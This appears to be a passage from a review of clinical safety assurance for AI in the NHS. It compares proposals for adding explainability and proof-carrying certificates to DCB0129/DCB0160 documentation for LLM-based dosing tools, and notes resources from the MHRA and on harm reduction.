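*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) is the proposal closest to the English standards. It would add explainability evidence to the existing DCB0129 and DCB0160 documents at five points, from hazard identification to monitoring after release. A safety officer could adopt this without creating a new type of document. For LLMs, the proposed evidence includes summaries of the chain of thought. Gigiu says these help clinicians understand how a model reached its conclusions, but the experiments on faithfulness give reason to doubt that.

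Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and lists tests that change the input, but describes using these tests with LLMs as experimental. For a dosing system, the tests would be stronger evidence than the explanations. The only worked example is a simulated sepsis warning tool based on vital signs and laboratory data, so the framework remains untested on an LLM.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an example closer to the apixaban case. Its example system assesses whether a 62-year-old with atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease is a candidate for a direct oral anticoagulant, the class of drugs that includes apixaban. The system draws on US and European guidelines, the patient's chart, the hospital's list of approved drugs and databases of drug interactions, and checks these sources for contradictions. Such a check might have caught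 the confusion between the US and European dosing rules. The example ends with a completed assurance card, but all its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet validated the card as a whole.

Hospitals can find more modest tools in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, which includes a log for clinical prompts and model versions and a form for reporting incidents and near misses. The web page for MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* also has detailed case studies by participating developers. A manufacturer writing its first change plan could learn from the Safe Summarisation example, although the case studies are not MHRA guidance.
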